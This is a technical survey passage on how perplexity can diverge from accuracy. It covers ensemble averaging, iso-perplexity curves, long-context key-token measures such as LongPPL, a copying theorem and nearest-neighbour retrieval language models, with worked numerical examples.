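| Probabilities of the right token | Passes that rank it first | Average loss of the passes | Loss of the averaged prediction | Greedy choice after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 1.108 | 0.836 | wrong |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 1 of 3 | 0.567 | 0.511 | right |

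The loss falls in both cases. In the first, two of the three predictions are correct, but both have low confidence, so averaging them with one confident mistake gives the wrong choice. In the second, the average is correct because one confident correct prediction outweighs two low-confidence mistakes.

Classification error is not convex, and Mattei and Garreau found that adding members to an ensemble can increase it. Under some technical conditions, adding members eventually makes mistakes steadily rarer if the average over infinitely many members would rank the right answer first, and steadily more common if that average would rank it last. They trained a small image classifier to tell melanomas from a type of benign skin growth, and averaged predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. On the 443 test images, log-loss fell steadily as the number of predictions grew, while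 accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that the full average got right and fell on those it got wrong.

The same thing can happen to a single token in a math solution. Suppose the passes give the right token an average probability of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between passes, and there is one rival. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single pass ranks the right token first about 31% of the time. An average of four passes ranks it first 16% of the time, an average of 16 passes 2%, and an average of 64 passes almost never. The expected loss meanwhile falls from about 0.83 to 0.80, so each added pass improves perplexity while making the model less likely to write the right token.

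Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged prediction is at least as good as a typical noisy pass, but a tuner wants to beat the original model, which runs without noise. If the original model gave the right token a probability of 0.6, its loss would be 0.511, which is better than the 0.693 from averaging 0.8 and 0.2. Noise can raise the loss of a typical pass by more than averaging lowers it, which is one reason why high routing temperatures hurt Roster of Experts.

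Averaging probabilities over the passes can improve perplexity on a whole text by raising very low probabilities, even if it slightly lowers high ones. Suppose the original model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05, and averaging changes these to 0.95 and 0.10. The first change adds 0.031 to the total loss and the second removes 0.693, so perplexity falls from 4.52 to 3.24. If the same other token is the most probable choice at the second position before and after averaging, greedy decoding makes the same two choices as before. In that case, averaging has much the same effect as raising the temperature. Some of Roster of Experts' improvement in perplexity on math may be of this kind, which could be tested by fitting a temperature to the original model and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

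### Recent experiments that measured both

The same gap appears in language models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains a few small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a range of plausible values for these matrices, so the model can average its predictions over several random draws from that range.

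Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, tested one such method on commonsense questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and on math with models of 14 and 30 billion parameters. The method reduced log-loss by up to 76%, while accuracy stayed close to that of competing methods. In their explanation, the average update their method learns has the same form as an ordinary LoRA update, so both methods can fit the same functions, but they follow different training paths and end up with different levels of confidence. They also trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, so the fall in loss may not come from averaging alone.

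Accuracy can also improve while perplexity gets worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that conventional language models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had begun to rise. These tests compare the probabilities of the supplied answers, so a model can assign a lower probability to every answer and still do better if the probabilities of the wrong answers fall more. For example, the loss on the right answer might rise from 2.0 to 2.6 while the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 2.1 to 3.2. Perplexity on the right answer is then worse, but its lead has grown from 0.1 to 0.6. In the experiment, the gap between the losses on right and wrong answers kept widening after validation loss had passed its best point. Performance on code-writing benchmarks also usually started to decline later than validation loss started to rise.

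### How much accuracy a confident model needs

In all of these cases, perplexity depends on both how often the model is right and how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues, whose theorem about copying appears in the next section, worked out how the two trade off. They assume that every prediction is a choice between two options, and that the model always gives its first choice probability $1-\gamma$ and the other $\gamma$.

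Let $a$ be the share of predictions that the model gets right. In those cases the right option has a probability of $1-\gamma$, and in the rest it has $\gamma$. The average loss is therefore

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

Now compare this with a model that has confidence $1-\gamma'$ and accuracy $a'$. Writing $L$ for the log-perplexity of the first model, the two score the same when

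$$L = -a'\log(1-\gamma') - (1-a')\log\gamma'$$

Solving for $a'$ gives the accuracy at which perplexity cannot tell the two models apart:

$$a' = \frac{L + \log\gamma'}{\log\gamma' - \log(1-\gamma')}$$

The second model has the lower perplexity if its accuracy is above this value. Veličković and colleagues call the plot of $a'$ against the new confidence an iso-perplexity curve.

A model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.714. For a model with a confidence of 0.8, $\log\gamma'$ is −0.223 and $\log(1-\gamma')$ is −1.609, so the accuracy that gives the same log-perplexity is (0.714 − 1.609) / (−1.609 + 0.223), or 64.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

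| Accuracy at a confidence of 0.6 | Log-perplexity | Accuracy that gives the same score at a confidence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.714 | 64.6% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 67.5% |
| 70% | 0.632 | 70.5% |
| 80% | 0.592 | 73.4% |
| 90% | 0.551 | 76.3% |

A less accurate model can have lower perplexity than a more accurate one, at both low and high accuracy. A model with 50% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.714, compared with 0.778 for a model with 60% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8. Similarly, a model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.500, compared with 0.551 for a model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6.

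Raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the log loss by 0.288 on each right answer and raises it by 0.693 on each wrong one, so the two effects cancel at an accuracy of 70.7%. Above that accuracy, a model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy falls somewhat. Below it, a more confident model needs more right answers to lower its perplexity. The required accuracy rises with confidence: the model with 50% accuracy would need to reach 84.7% at a confidence of 0.99 to keep its perplexity from rising, and a perfectly confident model would have to be right every time.

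Temperature scaling would solve the problem in this simplified setting. Temperature changes $\gamma$ but not $a$, and the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. With each model's temperature set to that point, the model with 90% accuracy has a log-perplexity of 0.325 and the one with 76.3% has 0.548, so the more accurate model has the lower perplexity.

That remedy depends on the assumption of uniform confidence, which real models do not satisfy. Consider two models that are both right 80% of the time and both perfectly calibrated. One always has a confidence of 0.8. The other has a confidence of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.61 on the other half. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.50 and the second 0.36. The second model's perplexity is lower because its confidence better distinguishes the questions it is likely to get right, but it gives no more right answers. Veličković and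 colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their assumption. A real model's perplexity and accuracy may not match any single value of $\gamma$, so the curves show why a wrong choice can happen but do not measure how often it does.

### The parity experiment

Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on parity to see how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. The model reads a string of bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so the answer for 01010 is 0 and the answer for 11010 is 1. The rule is simple, but transformers have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they trained on.

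They trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. They then tested each copy on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. For each test they recorded log-perplexity, micro-F1 (which equals accuracy when every question has exactly one answer), and the average entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident.

If perplexity were a perfect guide, accuracy would rise steadily as log-perplexity fell, giving a correlation close to −1. On strings of familiar lengths, the correlation was −0.94. As training went on, the model became more confident and was right more often, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy.

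On the 128-bit strings, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy was also one of the most confident, but its perplexity was among the worst, so a tuner choosing by perplexity on long strings would have rejected it. The iso-perplexity curves predict this pattern. The later copies kept the confidence they had gained on short strings, and each confident mistake on a long string added heavily to their loss.

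The experiment covers one small model on one task, and the copies of that model differ in their training, not in how they run. Because parity is hard at unfamiliar lengths, the copies' accuracies on the 128-bit strings may have differed very little, in which case their ranking would be partly due to chance. The strong correlation on familiar lengths is more reliable than the result on 128-bit strings.

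## How averaging over tokens hides the mistakes that decide an answer

Perplexity gives every token of a reference solution equal weight, but only a few tokens decide whether the final answer is right. A new setting can therefore improve perplexity through many small gains on easy tokens while making the model worse at the hard ones.

### Five tokens out of a hundred

Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens. Ninety-five are routine, such as "so", "the" and the units. The other five are key tokens, such as the one that determines whether to multiply or divide, and each has only one alternative, which is wrong. A new setting raises the probability of every routine token from 0.90 to 0.93 and lowers the probability of every key token from 0.60 to 0.45.

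| Tokens | Probability before | Probability after | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 routine tokens | 0.90 | 0.93 | 10.01 | 6.89 |
| 5 key tokens | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.55 | 3.99 |
| All 100 | | | 12.56 | 10.89 |

Dividing the totals by 100 and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 1.134 before and 1.115 after, so someone tuning for perplexity would keep the new setting. But a wrong token at each of the five key positions now has a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding gets all five wrong, whereas it got them all right before. One wrong key token is usually enough to make the answer wrong.

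Each key token adds almost nine times as much loss as each routine token removes, but there are nineteen times as many routine tokens. The probability of each key token could have fallen to 0.32 before perplexity stopped improving. The effect of key tokens on perplexity depends on their share of the text, so if only one token in a thousand were a key token, its fall from 0.60 to 0.45 would add only 0.0003 to the log-perplexity. Perplexity over the five key tokens alone rises from 1.67 to 2.22, which would have revealed the problem.

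### Low perplexity with the needed text out of reach

Long documents provide the best evidence for this mechanism, because researchers can identify the tokens that depend on a distant passage. After the main training, developers often extend a model's context window, the longest text it can process at once. Many have cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that the extension worked.

*Giraffe* (2023) gave early evidence of this problem by comparing several versions of the LLaMA model extended to handle longer texts. Perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle. Below that limit, accuracy on retrieval tasks dropped steeply as the text grew, but perplexity hardly reflected the drop.

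Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. They measured log-perplexity on 76,000-token chunks of 50 books. To test retrieval, they gave each model 3,200 lines that each named a person and that person's cat, then asked for one cat's name. They also ran the older LLaMA2 on the books, with only the 4,000 tokens before each prediction as context.

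| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Cats' names retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 6.54 | 6.5% |
| LLaMA2, last 4,000 tokens only | 1.935 | 6.92 | not tested |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 7.40 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 7.92 | 38% |

YaRN had the lowest perplexity but was by far the worst at retrieval. LongLoRA also beat it at summarising meetings and answering questions about stories. LLaMA2 could not use anything from an earlier chapter, yet it had lower perplexity than two models that could. The comparison slightly favours LLaMA2, because the other models started each chunk with no preceding text. Three models are also too few to establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the two measures are unrelated in general.

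Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, ran a cleaner test by changing only how one model handles long text. Many language models track the distance between tokens with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the model's internal vectors by angles that grow with position. In a text longer than any in training, some angles fall outside the range the model has learned. YaRN, the method used in the table's YaRN model, rescales the rotations to keep them within range. It can be applied at inference time, without retraining.

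Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN on texts up to twice the training length. As a baseline, they cropped each text to the training length by discarding its earliest part. Both methods kept perplexity constant but failed to retrieve information placed far from the question. The baseline had no access to the discarded text, so its steady perplexity shows how little the average depends on that text. The researchers attribute YaRN's failure to the way it rescales the rotations in the position encoding. The rescaling most distorts the slowest rotations, which the model uses to match content across long distances.

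They also trained models with half a billion parameters and measured retrieval at twice the training length, with 500 trials per task. When the model had to find the item stored under one specified key among several, YaRN succeeded 0.5% of the time. Their method, DroPE, which removes the position embeddings after training and briefly retrains the model at the original length, succeeded 41.6% of the time. Someone who checked only that YaRN kept perplexity steady would have missed this difference.

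### How LongPPL finds key tokens

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether averaging over tokens was the problem. They used LongEval, a benchmark in which the model reads many labelled lines and must report the number on one of them. The standard response repeats the question's wording and ends with the number. They computed perplexity separately for the number, which requires finding the distant line, and for the rest of the response, which a model can write from the question alone.

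| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | LongEval accuracy | Perplexity on answer tokens | Perplexity on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Over the 15 prompt lengths they tested, perplexity on the answer tokens tracked accuracy closely. Perplexity on the other tokens barely changed.

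Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed a way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. They run a capable model, the evaluator, twice on each token. One run supplies all the preceding text and the other only the last K tokens. The long-short difference is

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

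In the paper's example, a story begins by naming Sarah's dog Buddy and much later mentions that Sarah likes to play with Buddy. The evaluator gives the later "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 when it sees the whole story and 0.1 when it sees only the nearby sentences, so the difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.08. A word with a probability of 0.6 in both runs has a difference of zero.

A token counts as key if it meets two conditions. Its long-short difference must exceed 2, so the distant text multiplies its probability by more than 7.4. Its log-probability with the full text must also exceed −2, a probability above 0.135, which excludes tokens that the evaluator cannot predict well even with all the text. On LongEval, where the right selection is known, the difference alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and using both conditions raised accuracy to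 98.2%.

LongPPL is perplexity computed over the set $\mathcal{K}$ of key tokens only:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The evaluator chooses the tokens, and the model under test supplies the probabilities. Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 US government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with K set to 4,096. They then correlated LongPPL with scores on LongEval, LongBench and RULER. LongBench covers tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and RULER consists of synthetic tasks such as retrieving items from long texts. As in the parity experiment, a perfect guide to benchmark scores would have a correlation of −1.

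| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights instead of a cut-off | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL without the second condition | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The paper's plots give slightly different correlations for ordinary perplexity, such as −0.18 for LongBench, but none is close to −1. The last row tests a simpler explanation, that LongPPL only picks out phrases that occur earlier in the text.

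The evaluator used for the table has 72 billion parameters, but one with 8 billion worked about as well, with correlations of −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. Computing LongPPL with the smaller evaluator took three to four times as long as computing ordinary perplexity. But a model cannot be its own evaluator. When each of the nine models selected its own key tokens, their scores all fell between 1.64 and 1.92, probably because a weak model selects only the tokens that distant text already helps it predict.

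These are correlations across a handful of models, but a training experiment supports them. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books with a loss that gives up to five times the usual weight to tokens that distant text helps predict. After 100 training steps, its LongEval accuracy was 46%, compared with 24% for the ordinary loss, and its RULER score was 48.3, compared with 38.6. The gain on LongBench was only 0.6 points. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, the RULER score hardly changed.

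### How far the LongPPL result carries over

Ordinary perplexity probably fails in the nine-model comparison partly because the models split text differently. Five of them (Mixtral, Mistral, FILM, CLEX and YaRN) use vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens and have perplexities from 3.67 to 4.47. The other four have vocabularies at least twice as large and perplexities from 4.97 to 5.42. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. But perplexity also ranks the first five models poorly. FILM has the highest perplexity of the five but the second-lowest LongPPL of all nine.

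The evidence is mixed on whether perplexity works well for models that share a vocabulary, as it should if vocabulary were the whole explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on government reports correlated significantly with retrieval and benchmark scores when researchers extended one model, LLaMA2-7B, with several methods. Comparing versions of one model is closer to tuning an inference-time method than comparing unrelated models is.

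In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data with the same vocabulary. The models differed only in small design choices, such as how they normalise the numbers inside the attention layers. After the same procedure had extended their context windows, their scores on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Perplexity on 11 held-out texts, measured before the extension, explained between about 0% and 39% of the variation in these scores. Forecasting an ability a model does not have yet is harder than describing one it has, but even the loss at the end of the extension training, on texts of 64,000 tokens, explained only 6%.

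LongPPL correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER in this experiment, but it misranked some models. Fifteen of the models used sliding-window attention, in which three out of four layers can look back only 4,096 tokens. All fifteen had a LongPPL above 4.2, and the other eleven were below 3.9, but the two groups' HELMET scores overlapped. One sliding-window model scored 53.7 on HELMET with a LongPPL of 4.28, while a model with full attention scored 42.9 with a LongPPL of 3.83.

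Restricting the average to key tokens also makes it noisier. Fang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports have a long-short difference above 2. If losses vary as much among key tokens as among the others, an average over so few has a standard error more than three times as large as an average over all tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that documents with fewer than ten key tokens often gave unstable, sometimes extremely large scores, and excludes them. The measure is steady with enough text. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for log-LongPPL from model size and amount of training, and it predicted the values for larger models to within 2% on average.

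LongPPL's main limitation for math solutions is that it selects tokens that depend on distant text, whereas a short solution has everything it needs nearby. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out reasoning steps for Gemma 3 4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter model. Two versions of LongPPL, with K at 64 and 256, had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. So the evidence supports averaging over the tokens that matter, but LongPPL's method for finding them does not transfer to short reasoning problems.

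### Copying a string with one bit changed

Veličković and colleagues proved that averaging must hide some mistakes in long texts. They used the copying task, in which a model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then must write out the same bits. Solving a math problem also often requires copying a number correctly from one line to the next.

Their proof uses a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to two prompts of the same length that end in the same token. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a fraction δ > 0 such that if the prompts differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompts. So in a long enough prompt, changing one token other than the last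 can hardly affect the prediction.

The theorem applies to transformers with compact position embeddings, meaning the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text is. Most current models meet this condition, including those that use RoPE. Pasten and colleagues checked the effect by asking several models to continue a string of 190 zeros. They made 100 copies of the string, each with one randomly placed zero changed to a one. The change did not alter any model's next token in any of the copies.

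The copying result follows in four steps:

1. Take a string α that the model copies correctly at every length, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, which is above one half.
2. Flip one bit of α to make a second string, β. The two differ in one position out of N, which is a smaller fraction than δ once N is large enough. The model's probabilities for β then differ from those for α by at most ε.
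3. Choose ε smaller than the amount by which 1 − γ exceeds one half. When the model reads β, every bit of α still has more than half the probability, so greedy decoding writes α. The copy of β is therefore wrong.
4. Compute the log-perplexity of β. At every position except the flipped one, the right bit is the same for both strings and its loss is nearly the same. The loss at the flipped bit may be very large, but the limits of computer arithmetic cap it, and dividing by N shrinks its effect towards zero.

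The log-perplexity of β therefore approaches that of α as the strings get longer. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of β approaches zero, the best possible score, although the model never copies β correctly.

Suppose the model gives each bit of α a probability of 0.99 and keeps these probabilities when it reads β. It then gives the correct value of the flipped bit a probability of 0.01.

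| Bits in the string | Perplexity on α (copied correctly) | Perplexity on β (copied wrongly) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.058 |
| 1,000 | 1.010 | 1.015 |
| 10,000 | 1.010 | 1.011 |

This formula assumes that the model reads its own output while copying, but the conclusion also holds under teacher forcing. The context after the model's mistake would then include the flipped bit, so the last tokens would differ and the theorem would not cover the next prediction. That adds at most one more capped loss, whose contribution to the average also shrinks as N grows.

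The proof assumes greedy decoding. With sampling, Veličković and colleagues show that the chance of writing anything other than α in response to β is at most N(γ + ε). This bound is informative only if the model is extremely confident. With γ at 0.0001 and ε negligible, the bound is 10% for a string of 1,000 bits, but it exceeds 100% for strings longer than 10,000 bits. The proof also requires a string that the model copies confidently at every length, which no finite experiment can confirm. It shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

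Experiments with a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and then with Gemma 3 4B, tested whether the effect appears at practical lengths. At each length, α was all zeros and β was the same except for a one at the end. Putting the one at the end made the test demanding, because Pasten and colleagues found that models respond most to changes near the end of a prompt. As the strings grew, the model's probabilities for the two strings moved closer together and their log-perplexities converged. The model remained likely to copy α, but its probability of copying β collapsed.

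Gemma's results were noisy because its vocabulary contains far more than the three symbols in the proof and it is bad at counting. It sometimes tried to start a new line or end its reply before it had written all the bits. This distorted the probabilities and perplexities at some lengths, so Veličković and colleagues drew trend lines to show the overall direction. The results still agree with the theorem, but the small transformer demonstrates it more clearly.

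### Which tokens account for a difference in perplexity

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the difference in perplexity between two texts comes from the tokens that should matter. They used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They call the words that differ pivotal tokens.

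Each prompt contains both sentences and labels one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. A second version swaps the sentences, so that the labels are wrong. The model is correct on a pair if it gives the correctly labelled prompt the lower perplexity. Prins and colleagues then computed each token's perplexity (one divided by its probability) in both prompts. They added up the absolute differences between the two prompts and calculated the share that came from the pivotal tokens. A second score also accounts for the direction of the change and subtracts the contribution of a typical token.

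They tested four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. With sentences made of nonsense words, one of which they replaced with a real word, most of the difference came from that word, as it should. On the second score, the results for real sentences varied by task:

- For pairs in which one sentence is ambiguous, the pivotal tokens drove the difference most strongly and sometimes accounted for all of it.
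- For grammar pairs like the one about Katherine, and for pairs that test whether a noun can sensibly perform an action, they accounted for at most about half.
- For pairs that contrast a stereotype with its opposite, they also accounted for up to half, and the full stops at the ends of the sentences contributed too.

Accuracy was not correlated with the share that came from the pivotal tokens, so a model could prefer the right prompt largely because of words that had nothing to do with the grammar. This may be reasonable for the stereotype pairs, since their meaning depends on the whole sentence.

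The shares depend heavily on the scale used, which is one divided by the token's probability. Prins and colleagues chose it over the logarithm because it spikes sharply at very unlikely tokens, which they wanted to detect. But a rare name whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 changes by 50 on this scale, while a key token that falls from 0.60 to 0.45 changes by only 0.56, so an unimportant rare word can take up most of the total. On the log scale, which perplexity averages, the changes are 0.69 and 0.29.

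The same calculation can compare two settings on one reference solution. In the 100-token example, the five key tokens account for 45% of the total absolute change, and their change is in the wrong direction. Neither fact can be seen from the overall perplexity. Applying this calculation to a real solution requires someone to mark the key tokens first, as in the minimal-pair benchmarks.

### Whether the average or the logarithm is at fault

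Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails on long texts because it averages over too many tokens that do not matter, rather than because log-probability is a bad measure of each prediction. LongPPL supports this explanation, since it changes only which tokens are averaged and correlates far better with the benchmarks.

Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging causes the copying result and acknowledge that LongPPL might avoid this result because it averages over far fewer tokens. But they argue that the log-probability is also at fault, since it depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether the model is right. Their iso-perplexity curves, covered in the previous section, show this for single predictions, where there are no routine tokens to hide a mistake.

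Averaging can hide a mistake even when perplexity is computed only on the tokens that decide an answer. Suppose a solution has five such tokens, each with a single rival. Setting A gives each correct token a probability of 0.55. Setting B gives four of them 0.95 and the fifth 0.40. Perplexity on these tokens is 1.82 for A and 1.25 for B, so someone tuning for low perplexity would choose B. But greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, gets all five right under A and misses the fifth under B, where the rival has a probability of 0.60.

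Replacing the log-probability with another per-token score does not solve the problem if the average still covers every token. For example, a tuner could count how often the model's first choice matches the reference. A setting that gains six matches on routine tokens but loses the matches on all five key tokens would then score one match higher.

The logarithm seems to matter on long texts too. LongPPL's second condition removes tokens to which the evaluator gives a probability below 0.135. Without this condition, the correlation with LongBench weakens from −0.96 to −0.34, even though every token counted still benefits strongly from distant text. The logarithm penalizes low-probability tokens most heavily, so some of LongPPL's success may come from leaving out the tokens on which log-probability works worst. Fang and colleagues, however, regard these tokens simply as too hard to predict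 with any amount of context.

LongPPL may also work well because the nine models differ so much, with scores from 2.08 to 3.70. Differences that large usually mean some models get many more key tokens right. Two settings of the same model might differ by only a few hundredths, which a change in confidence alone can produce.

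## Nearest-neighbour retrieval lowers perplexity but does not improve reasoning

A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, looks up similar passages in a large collection of text before it predicts each token. Khandelwal and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and it works with any trained model without changing its weights. It lowers perplexity on text that resembles the collection, often by a lot. Several groups have since tested whether it also improves the text a model writes or its accuracy on questions. On reasoning tasks, it has mostly made no difference or done slight harm.

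### How a kNN-LM predicts a token

The method needs a datastore, which a researcher builds once by running the model over the collection. At each position, the model computes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers that represents the context so far. The program saves this vector with the token that came next, so the datastore holds roughly one entry per token of text.

To predict a new token, the program then does the following:

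1. It takes the model's vector for the current context.
2. It finds the k entries in the datastore whose vectors are closest to it.
3. It turns these neighbours into a probability distribution. Each neighbour adds weight to the token that followed it, and closer neighbours add more.
4. It mixes this retrieved distribution with the model's own, giving the retrieved one a weight of λ.

If $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$ and $y_i$ is the token stored with it, the probability of a token $y$ is

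$$p(y) = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} e^{-d_i/\sigma}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i/\sigma}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

The retrieval temperature σ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance.

Suppose the context is "The 1900 Olympic Games took place in", and the model gives "London" a probability of 0.50 and the right answer, "Paris", 0.30. The four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and their stored tokens are "Paris", "Paris", "London" and "Rome". With σ = 1, the retrieved distribution gives "Paris" 0.77 and "London" 0.21. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives "Paris" 0.417 and "London" 0.427. The perplexity of the right token falls from 3.33 to 2.40, but greedy decoding still outputs "London". With λ = 0.3, it would output "Paris".

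Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, worked out when this kind of mixture changes the greedy choice between two tokens. If the retrieved distribution puts all its probability on one token, that token wins unless the model's probability for the other is higher by at least λ/(1−λ). This threshold is 0.11 when λ is 0.1 and 0.33 when λ is 0.25. When λ exceeds 0.5, such a distribution always overrides the model, even when the model was right.

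Researchers usually choose λ, k and σ by validation perplexity, partly because this is quick. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) spent hours retrieving the neighbours for their validation text once, then saved them and tried all their values of λ in under five minutes. The gains from retrieving more neighbours eventually level off. When Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to GPT-2 Large in *MLP Memory*, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.43 to 10.30 with one neighbour, 9.43 with 1,024 and 9.42 with 2,048.

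### Lower perplexity without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, on WikiText-103 and added retrieval from a datastore of the same Wikipedia articles. Retrieval lowered the model's validation perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. It also lowered the perplexity of TRIME, a model trained from the start to work with retrieval, from 17.0 to 15.5.

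Both models then generated 150-token continuations of 5,000 passages, given the first 100 tokens of each. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.25 for GPT-2 and 0.3 for TRIME, the values earlier work had recommended for low perplexity.

| Measure | Better if | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small with retrieval | TRIME | TRIME with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (similarity to human text overall) | higher | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
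| Perplexity of the output under GPT-3 | lower | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| RankGen (relevance to the opening) | higher | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Overlap of names with the real continuation | higher | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | lower | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Retrieval made the text slightly less repetitive but did not help consistently on anything else. The small MAUVE gain for GPT-2 appeared with top-p sampling but became a small loss with top-k sampling and with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step.

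Three professional English teachers and editors then each compared the same 45 pairs of continuations, without knowing which model had written each one. They chose the plain GPT-2 text 51% of the time and the retrieval text 49%. They found the choice hard in 37% of cases, and all three agreed on 17 of the 45 pairs. With 135 judgements, the test could have missed a real preference of several points in either direction, but it rules out a large improvement.

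### Why most tokens got worse

Retrieval raised the probability of only 42% of the correct tokens in the test passages and lowered it for the other 58%. Perplexity still improved because the mixture limits how far a token's probability can fall, while allowing it to rise many times over. A token's probability cannot fall below (1−λ) times what the model alone gave it, so with λ at 0.25 its loss can rise by at most 0.288. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.9, its loss falls by 5.4, which is enough to offset the maximum increase on 18 other tokens.

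*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the probabilities of individual tokens in Wikipedia text. The table below also shows what those probabilities would become in a mixture with λ = 0.25, the paper's setting for kNN-LM.

| Correct token | Plain model | Retrieved distribution | Mixture | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacobi", in the actor's name Derek Jacobi | 0.12% | 9.39% | 2.44% | −3.01 |
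| "1906", the launch year of a battleship | 1.57% | 40.62% | 11.33% | −1.98 |
| "on", in "role on the television series" | 45.51% | 8.07% | 36.15% | +0.23 |
| "C", after squadrons "A" and "B" | 63.04% | 10.76% | 49.97% | +0.23 |

The perplexity of these four tokens falls to about a third of its former value. But the model would still sample "Jacobi" only about once in forty attempts, and would be less likely than before to sample the two easy words. As in the previous section, averaging hides small losses on ordinary words behind large gains on rare names.

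It also explains two findings that seem to contradict each other. Drozdov and colleagues grouped tokens by part of speech and found that retrieval lowered perplexity in every group, by 16.3% for adjectives. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the probability of most tokens in every group, and raised it for fewer than 40% of adjectives. The base models differed, but both results can be true of the same model, since a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

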